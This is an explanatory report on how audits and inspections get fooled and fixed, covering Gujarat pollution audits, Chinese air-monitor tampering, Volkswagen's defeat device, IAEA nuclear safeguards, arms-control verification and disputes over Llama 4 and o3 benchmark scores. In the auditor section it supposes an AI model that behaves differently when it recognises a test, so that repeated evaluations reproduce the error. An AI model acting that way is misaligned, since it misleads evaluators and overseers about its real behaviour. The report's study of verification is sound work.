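The reform made reports more accurate but did not measurably increase the share of plants that submitted them. In the first year, 70 percent of plants in the reformed group and 74 percent in the control group submitted an audit, and in the second year 70 and 64 percent did. Chance could explain both differences. Some of the missing plants had closed or said the rules did not apply to them. But Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants chose not to file, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The law allowed the regulator to close a plant for not filing, but some owners apparently considered that less risky than reporting their pollution.

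Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions, and that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges that ran the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

### China's switch to automated monitors

China automated part of its air pollution reporting. The central government had judged city leaders partly on environmental results since 2005, while local authorities ran the stations that measured the air. After declaring a "war on pollution" in 2013, the central government had automatic monitors installed in nearly all cities. They send their readings to a national centre every hour for immediate publication.

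*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the switch to estimate how far the earlier figures had understated pollution. The researchers used news reports to find the date of automation for 654 stations in 123 cities, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. They then compared each station's reported levels of PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across, just before and just after that date. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, assumes that air quality does not change abruptly on the day a city replaces its monitors, so any sudden jump comes from the reporting. Because the cities switched on different days, a single spell of bad weather or a new national policy cannot explain a jump in all of them.

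Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were accurate, the old figures had shown only about 74 percent of the true level (1 divided by 1.35). Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

The jump could be due to either deliberate falsification or faults in older equipment, but other evidence points to falsification. Yang's conference slides, *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026), cite a 2014 study by Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang of the period when cities counted their own "blue sky days". The study found that the readings clustered at the cutoff for a blue sky day. Faulty equipment would not produce that pattern, which resembles the one in Gujarat.

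Better measurement also changed what officials did about pollution. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to compare air quality near automatic monitors with air quality farther away. Pollution near the monitors fell by 3.2 percent relative to more distant areas, because local governments concentrated their efforts there. Accurate readings could therefore exaggerate how much cleaner a city had become, as Goodhart's law predicts.

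### Tampering with the sensors

An automatic monitor measures the air that reaches its sensor, and some officials found ways to change that air. In early 2016 a station in Xi'an moved to a university rooftop. A private company maintained the station under a contract with the central government, and unauthorised people were not allowed inside. A man named Li used the move to obtain the station's key and memorise its password. He and several others then stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers.

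Readings from neighbouring stations helped expose the fraud. According to a summary of the court case on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the station's PM10 reading fell by 41 percent between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14 percent. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during an audit that day. Some of the group later deleted surveillance footage from the station. In 2017 a court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system.

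A larger case followed in the city of Linfen. In March 2017 the head of its environmental protection bureau ordered an official to find ways to "beautify" the air data. His helpers were to receive 3,000 yuan ($460) a month, and got masks and helmets to hide their identities. Zou (2018) reports in *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* that they tampered with monitors at six stations more than 100 times in a year. In 2018 a court sent 16 people to prison or detention. According to Yang, the tampering lowered readings by 30 to 50 percent, and staff of the private company that operated the stations were among those detained.

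In both cases the national centre became suspicious because the data looked abnormal. Such checks work best against crude fraud. Readings lowered by 5 percent might not stand out, and a comparison with neighbouring stations fails if someone has tampered with those too. Some forms of tampering do not require access to the equipment. In January 2018 the environment ministry said that mist cannons, which spray fine droplets to remove dust from the air, had interfered with monitoring. It did not disclose when this happened or how much the readings changed, according to Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018).

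Officials can also avoid reporting high pollution by not measuring it. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines whether local governments in the United States skip measurements when they expect dirty air. It compares the gaps in a monitor's data with the days on which the same government had issued a pollution alert. A monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33 percent fewer samples on alert days. Skipping polluted days would make the average too low even if every published reading were correct. The alerts can reveal this pattern because officials have to issue them before they know what the monitor will show.

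### Contracts for the companies that run the monitors

China's central government had tried to prevent local interference before the Linfen case. At the start of 2016 it had six private companies take over running nearly 1,500 stations from city authorities. It chose the companies by tender, assigned each one groups of cities in several provinces, and paid them itself. As in the Gujarat reform, those being monitored neither chose nor paid the people who took the measurements.

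City governments could still offer these companies other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined public contracts before and after the change. The probability that a city had given a contract to the company that would later run its monitors was 12.5 percent before the change, and it rose by 16.6 percentage points once the company was running them. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion, and the researchers found no effect where leaders were too close to retirement to benefit from good figures.

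After a city signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell, but satellite measurements did not change. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions for air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion in these cities cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the improvement from the reform.

Yang raises several objections. Most of the contracts were for running other local monitors, and a city might hire the company it already deals with for convenience. The contracts were also fairly small, and a company caught falsifying readings could lose its much larger business with the central government. The satellite data have a resolution of about 10 kilometres, so if a city moved polluting activity a few kilometres away from a station, the station would correctly record cleaner air while the satellite would show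 no change. Convenience does not easily explain the difference between leaders who could expect promotion and those who could not, so the contracts do look like an attempt to gain influence. The evidence that the companies then falsified readings is weaker. Yang also points out that a false reading costs a city more if it has to award a real contract than if it controls the monitors itself, so the reform may have helped even if collusion was common.

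In September 2026 China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). An environmental code that took effect in August explicitly bans substituting samples and fabricating records. Under a new campaign, agencies have to inspect themselves and list the problems they find, and officials will make spot checks for omissions. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, agencies would list serious fraud only if the penalty for admitting it were lower than the expected penalty for hiding it.

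### Volkswagen and payments for vaccinated children

Volkswagen cheated on a test that the government had designed. American regulators measured emissions by running cars on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the emission controls fully on, but reduced them on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same false result, so more frequent testing of that kind would not have made discovery more likely.

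Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy in 2013 and 2014 by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, in one case 15 to 35 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments were probably not at fault. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that commissioned the work, had hoped to show Europeans that diesel cars could be clean. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015 after regulators refused to approve its new models.

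Paying governments for vaccinations encouraged false reports. Gavi, an international fund for vaccines, offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of a common childhood vaccine. A government could earn the $20 and spend less by making up a child than by vaccinating one. In several African countries, official figures showed more progress than independent household surveys, in which interviewers ask families directly. The gap suggests that governments exaggerated their figures to the donors who paid them.

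Misreporting can also deceive governments. When some African countries replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates because schools now received money for each pupil they registered. Education ministries then passed on false totals that they may have believed. Donors or ministries could base payments on surveys instead, which local staff do not control, but surveys are infrequent and can miss small changes.

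### Auditors hired by the firms they check

In Gujarat, the same audit firms were lenient with plants that hired them and much more accurate with plants that did not. Professional qualifications and the threat of losing a licence did not prevent this. An audit by a firm that the audited company chose and paid is therefore weak evidence, unless someone else repeats some of the measurements. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. They suggest that large auditors with a reputation to protect may behave better than the small firms in Gujarat, but doubt that reputation is enough without supervision. Their example is the United States, where a few credit rating agencies dominated the market and still gave unreliable ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

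Paying auditors from a central fund removes only the most visible conflict of interest. A regulator should also ask what other business an auditor has, or hopes to get, with the company, as the Chinese contracts show. AI developers usually choose who tests their models before release, and an evaluator that accepts no fee may still want access to the next model.

Random assignment is harder where an auditor needs months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years then, so that they do not have to start again every year. Backchecks are easier to apply to AI. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of an AI model, whereas a factory's waste water may have changed by the time the second team arrives. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating the test will reproduce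 the error, as it did with Volkswagen, so the second evaluator would also need evidence from ordinary use.

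## Nuclear inspections in North Korea and Iraq

The regulator in Gujarat could close a factory that broke the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has no such power over a government. Its inspectors need the government's cooperation even to enter the country. But they have an advantage over most auditors, because radioactive material leaves traces that are very hard to fake.

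Most IAEA inspections follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must give the IAEA a *declaration*, a formal list of its nuclear material and facilities. An honest declaration helps a country obtain foreign nuclear technology, but an undetected false one helps just as much and may also let it build a bomb.

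### How inspectors check a declaration

Inspectors start with the accounts. For each facility they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result would be zero if every measurement were exact. The facility's operator measures every item, and inspectors re-measure some and compare the two values, as the IAEA (1982) explains in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*. Small differences are normal. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 8 kilograms. That is the IAEA's *significant quantity* of plutonium, roughly what a country needs for a first bomb. Accounts alone therefore cannot show that nobody has taken plutonium from such a plant.

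Inspectors cannot stay at every facility all year, so they put seals on containers and doors that they have already checked. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they do not have to measure the contents again. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings record activity between visits, for example around a pool of used reactor fuel.

Environmental swabs can reveal activities that an operator has not declared. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory analyses individual dust particles from the cloth. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons usually need about 90 percent. A highly enriched particle is therefore suspicious in a plant whose operator has declared only reactor fuel, though it may have an innocent origin. When inspectors found such particles in Iran in 2003, Iran said they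 had arrived on second-hand equipment. The IAEA later concluded that the evidence supported this explanation for most of the particles.

### How many items to inspect

Suppose a store holds N containers and the operator has secretly emptied d of them. An inspector who opens n containers at random misses any particular empty one with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all of them with a probability of about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. If b is the risk of failure that the inspector will accept, then

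n = N(1 − b<sup>1/d</sup>)

With 300 containers, ten of them empty, and a 5 percent risk of missing them all, this gives 300 × (1 − 0.05<sup>0.1</sup>), or about 78 containers. The number rises steeply when fewer containers are empty:

| Empty containers among 300 | Containers to open |
|---|---|
| 30 | 29 |
| 10 | 78 |
| 5 | 136 |
| 2 | 233 |
| 1 | 285 |

Krieger and Burr point out in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation. It errs on the side of opening too many containers, because each full container the inspector opens makes the remaining ones more likely to be empty. An exact calculation for ten empty containers gives a sample size of 77.

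The inspector does not know d, but can work out the smallest number of containers a cheat would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity of plutonium. If each container holds 0.8 kilograms, that number is ten. If each holds 8 kilograms, it is one, and the inspector has to open nearly all the containers. Real containers vary in how much they hold, and a cheat would empty the fullest ones first. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines how much this affects the calculation.

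A cheat could also take a little from every container. In the example, removing 3.3 percent from each of the 300 would yield 8 kilograms. Measurements from outside a container, such as neutron counts, have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so they might miss this. Chemical analysis of a small sample is accurate to between 0.1 and 1 percent, but it is slow and expensive. Inspectors therefore combine methods. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, show how to calculate how many items to check at each level, from a quick check of many to increasingly precise checks of fewer. A few precise checks can be enough because a cheat who takes a little from each container has to tamper with many of them.

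All these calculations assume that the list of containers is complete. Opening all 300 would not reveal a 301st in an unlisted warehouse.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year. They accounted for the declared material and reported no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors visited. The inspectors went only to agreed points where Iraq had declared material. The IAEA had the right to request a *special inspection* elsewhere, but had never used it to look for undeclared material.

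After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider powers. Iraq at first denied that it had an enrichment programme. In June 1991 inspectors chased a convoy of trucks leaving a military base and photographed large magnets on board, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The magnets were parts of machines for separating uranium isotopes. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

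Even then, Iraq's account was incomplete. It went on hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Inspectors learned what it had hidden only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fell out with the family and defected.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also secretly planned to build a bomb from nuclear material it had declared. It would extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring and finish the bomb before the agency could react. Wartime bombing ended the plan. The earlier inspection reports were correct when inspectors wrote them, but a visit every six months would have given little warning.

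### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its inspection agreement came into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. North Korea submitted its first declaration on 4 May 1992. The declaration contained surprises, Fischer (1997) recalls in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from a history of the agency. The IAEA had officially known of only a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly. North Korea now declared a reactor it had built itself, two much larger ones under construction, a fuel factory and a "radiochemical laboratory". The laboratory was a nearly finished reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

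North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated this from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990, and that its only earlier experience was a 1970s experiment that produced a few grams.

Inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the liquid waste from reprocessing. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and a little plutonium always remains in the waste. Plutonium and waste from one operation should therefore match, but these did not. In a briefing to the UN Security Council that the IAEA (1993) later published, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch implied that there was more plutonium than North Korea had declared, and also more waste.

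The analyses also suggested several reprocessing operations instead of one. Reprocessing removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. Laboratories can therefore use the amount of americium to work out when the plutonium was last purified, and samples of different ages point to different operations. However, the analyses could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

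The inspectors therefore looked for the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix said each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two likely storage sites near the reprocessing plant. In September 1992 North Korea let officials visit one of them, which appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. At the other site, someone had covered the structures with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

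The IAEA first asked for informal visits and permission to take samples. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It also objected to the IAEA's use of intelligence from another country, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's governing board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council only invited North Korea to comply.

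In a statement that the United Nations (1995) circulated, North Korea blamed part of the mismatch on an error in the IAEA's calculations and part on solution from the earlier experiment that had ended up in the waste tank. Such mixing could make waste look inconsistent with the declared plutonium, but it would not explain why North Korea had hidden the lower storey of a building. Inspectors could have tested the claim with samples from the two sites.

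North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993 but continued to obstruct inspections. Inspectors could also have found out how much plutonium it had made by examining the fuel in its reactor, because the condition of each rod depends on how long it has been in the core. But in May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel in a way that made the rods' history almost impossible to reconstruct. In October, an agreement with the United States froze the plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors, but delayed access to the waste sites for at least five years. The agreement collapsed in 2002, before inspectors had seen the sites, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

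### The Additional Protocol of 1997

In Iraq the IAEA had not looked beyond the declared sites. In North Korea it had tried to, but a special inspection amounted to an accusation, and the government refused it. The agency's answer was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts it has to declare much more:

- uranium mines
- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material
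- factories that make parts for enrichment machines
- exports of specialised equipment
- every building on a nuclear site

These activities leave records in several places, so a state hiding a programme is more likely to contradict something the IAEA already knows. For example, if a supplier country reports selling equipment that the buyer never mentions, the agency can ask where it went.

Inspectors also gain access to more places. They can usually visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and can take environmental samples. They can go to other places to resolve a question about the declaration. Such visits are a normal part of the arrangement, so requesting one is less of an accusation than requesting a special inspection. Under these rules, inspectors could have entered Iraq's other buildings at Tuwaitha and asked North Korea for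 prompt access to the suspected waste sites.

The protocol still does not let inspectors search a whole country, and they need a lead to find a small workshop far from any nuclear site. It is also voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Iran, which had applied it provisionally, stopped in 2021. For countries without the protocol, the IAEA's yearly conclusion normally covers only declared material. The agency will consider concluding that a country has no undeclared material only if the country has a protocol in force. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates checks of declared computing power from searches for undeclared data centres.

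### When inspection reveals too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government with nothing to hide often has a reason to refuse inspectors. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that the other side gains a dangerous advantage.

They set this out in a mathematical model. One state may arm in secret and another monitors it. In each period, a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more to the cheat than getting caught would be. If the programme has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. S is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, which a cheat loses on discovery or when the new weapon becomes known. Without the model's discount for future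 payoffs, honesty pays if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 5, G is 500 and S is 100. The right side is 45, so monitoring has to catch a hidden programme at least 39 percent of the time. If success is worth 900 instead of 500, the minimum rises to 83 percent. This explains why a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because one hidden bomb matters much more when nobody is supposed to have any.

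That is the minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because at some point inspectors learn so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build weapons aimed at the weaknesses they found. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement can work. If inspections never revealed such weaknesses, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, because the inspected state could open everything.

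Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections so it could make sure Germany remained weaker. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear had some basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that the weapons programmes were continuing, largely because they expected Iraq to be good at concealing them. Iraq had hidden weapons successfully before, so the lack of direct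 evidence did not reassure the agencies.

The argument is less convincing for the last months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Inspectors had returned in November 2002 with wide access, and in March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, which suggests that better inspections might not have prevented the war. Coe and Vaynman also had to infer motives from historical records. Iraq in the late 1990s and North Korea in 1993 gave similar reasons for keeping inspectors out, although Iraq had ended its weapons programmes and North Korea very probably had undeclared plutonium. Refusing inspectors on security grounds is therefore weak evidence either way about whether a country is hiding something.

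The model alone does not explain why governments that have long refused inspections sometimes accept them. In a 2026 book, Vaynman attributes this to domestic politics. When a new leader or social unrest makes a rival less predictable, states that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections.

### Managed access and the zero-knowledge warhead test

The Additional Protocol allows *managed access*, which can reduce the danger. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens or limit which instruments inspectors bring, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer. The IAEA offered North Korea something similar. In December 1992 it said it only wanted to know what the space under the building was for, and in March 1993 it offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets if inspectors could still take samples. North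 Korea refused. Managed access depends on both sides agreeing about what the inspectors need to see, because a host can also use it to hide evidence. The same problem arises when AI developers redact evaluators' findings.

Inspecting warheads is harder. If two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads, each must check that the other is not handing over dummies, but most measurements that can identify a warhead also reveal secrets of its design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution in *Nature* that adapts the *zero-knowledge proof*, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

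The inspector first needs one warhead that is certainly genuine, perhaps from a randomly chosen missile in service. The test checks whether other warheads are identical to it. A beam of neutrons passes through each object being tested to a panel of detectors. The neutron counts would normally form an image of the object's interior, but the owner has secretly loaded each detector with a starting count that cancels the image. If the owner expects 300 neutrons at one detector and 700 at another, the starting counts are 700 and 300. A genuine warhead brings both to about 1,000, and the inspector sees a uniform panel. A dummy of a different shape or material makes some counts too high or too low.

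The owner could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a dummy. The owner must therefore prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the genuine warhead and which on the object under test. If one set suits the genuine warhead and the other suits a dummy, the fraud succeeds only half the time. After ten rounds with new sets, the chance of escaping detection is about one in 1,000.

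The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Two years later, a team that included Glaser and Goldston used real neutrons to distinguish different arrangements of metal cubes. No treaty uses the method yet. An honest mistake in the starting counts could reveal part of the warhead's design. The test can also only check warheads that the owner presents, so it can't detect hidden ones.

### American and Russian inspections

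The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The banned SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25 from the outside but had a different arrangement of warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without opening the missile, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes. INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States relied on its own intelligence to accuse Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty.

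New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two sides exchanged data regularly, and before the pandemic they made eighteen inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The treaty combined random checks with managed access. Inspectors could pick a missile at a base and count its warheads, but the host was allowed to cover them.

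Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, and both sides stopped sharing data. The United States kept estimating Russian forces with satellites and other intelligence. It concluded that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but it could not be more definite without inspections.

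New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification, but received no formal answer, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Russia's foreign minister said later in February that it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards new limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

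### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no routine inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union, which had a veto, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not send anyone to check. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Around the same time, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been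 in a narrow strip that ran from the laboratory in the direction the wind blew on 2 April.

Members later spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a secret weapons programme because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. It also argued that inspectors might expose commercial secrets and American defences against biological attack.

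## Benchmark scores from Llama 4, o3 and DeepSeek

Anyone with an account can usually check a commercial AI model's score by giving it questions and counting the right answers. Outsiders who have done this have mostly confirmed developers' scores. The disputes have been about which version of a model earned the score, what setup was used, and which other results the developer left out.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

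Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. If models A and B have scores R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of their matchups. The ranking matters to investors as well as users. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

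In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had taken second place on the Arena. But visitors had voted on "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had used the word "Experimental". However, readers were not told that the ranking did not apply to the model they could download.

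LMArena said Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contested match-ups and added the downloadable version of the model to its site, where it ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### The best of 27 scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 2 million Arena match-ups and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model in private and published only the score they liked best. Between January and March 2025, the paper counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from university laboratories. Meta's total rises to 43 if the Arena's separate image ranking is included.

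Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be too high. Suppose each score is the model's true level plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve. The probability that one score is less than x standard deviations above the true level is Φ(x), which standard tables give. The probability that all 27 scores are below that point is Φ(x)<sup>27</sup>. The best score therefore has an even chance of exceeding x when

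Φ(x)<sup>27</sup> = 0.5, so Φ(x) = 0.5<sup>1/27</sup> ≈ 0.975 and x ≈ 1.95

The best score averages slightly higher, about 2.0 standard deviations above the true level. A single test would produce a score that high only about once in 44 tries.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to the real site to see how large the scoring errors are. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score's margin of error was about 21 points. If this is the usual 95 percent margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

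The operator's reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, puts the advantage at about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 versions and collects 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes the standard deviation falls to about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high. The advantage also shrinks after release, because the new votes played no part in choosing the version. Another 27,000 votes would reduce a 14-point error to about 1.4 points.

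LMArena also objects that the paper's larger estimates come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the versions differ. The paper is inconsistent about these estimates. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

However, new votes correct only for luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. One scored 1,059 and the other 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of this gap may be chance, but a developer that tries 27 versions is also likely to find one whose style appeals to Arena voters. LMArena considers testing many versions useful because it helps developers identify their best model. That defence works only if the developer releases the version it tested, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

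Frequent testing also gives developers more of the questions that Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of them. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

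Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which has models on the Arena, and LMArena needs developers to keep submitting models. LMArena says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and lets any developer test as many versions as LMArena's systems can handle. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to permanently publish the score of every version tested. Readers could then tell whether a score was the best of two or the best of 27, which they couldn't learn from new votes.

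### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. No other model had solved more than about 2 percent. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said in the presentation that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on an answer.

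OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath benchmark, published a score of about 10 percent for the released model, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why OpenAI had reported a higher score. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems (180 from an early edition, while Epoch used 290 from a later one). ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, said that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before release.

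OpenAI's 25 percent score was real, but it came from a combination of model and computing power that customers could not buy. The December results also included a lower figure, close to the one Epoch later measured, but OpenAI featured the higher one in its presentation.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to The Decoder.

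If training data includes a test's questions or answers, researchers call the test *contaminated*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checks for contamination in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, by comparing its results on problems OpenAI has solutions to with its results on problems Epoch held back. On the main set, the model solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI had solutions to and 42 percent of the held-back ones. On the hardest problems, called Tier 4, it solved 55 percent of the held-back problems and 25 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is some evidence against cheating, but the main set has only 53 held-back problems, so a modest advantage could go unnoticed.

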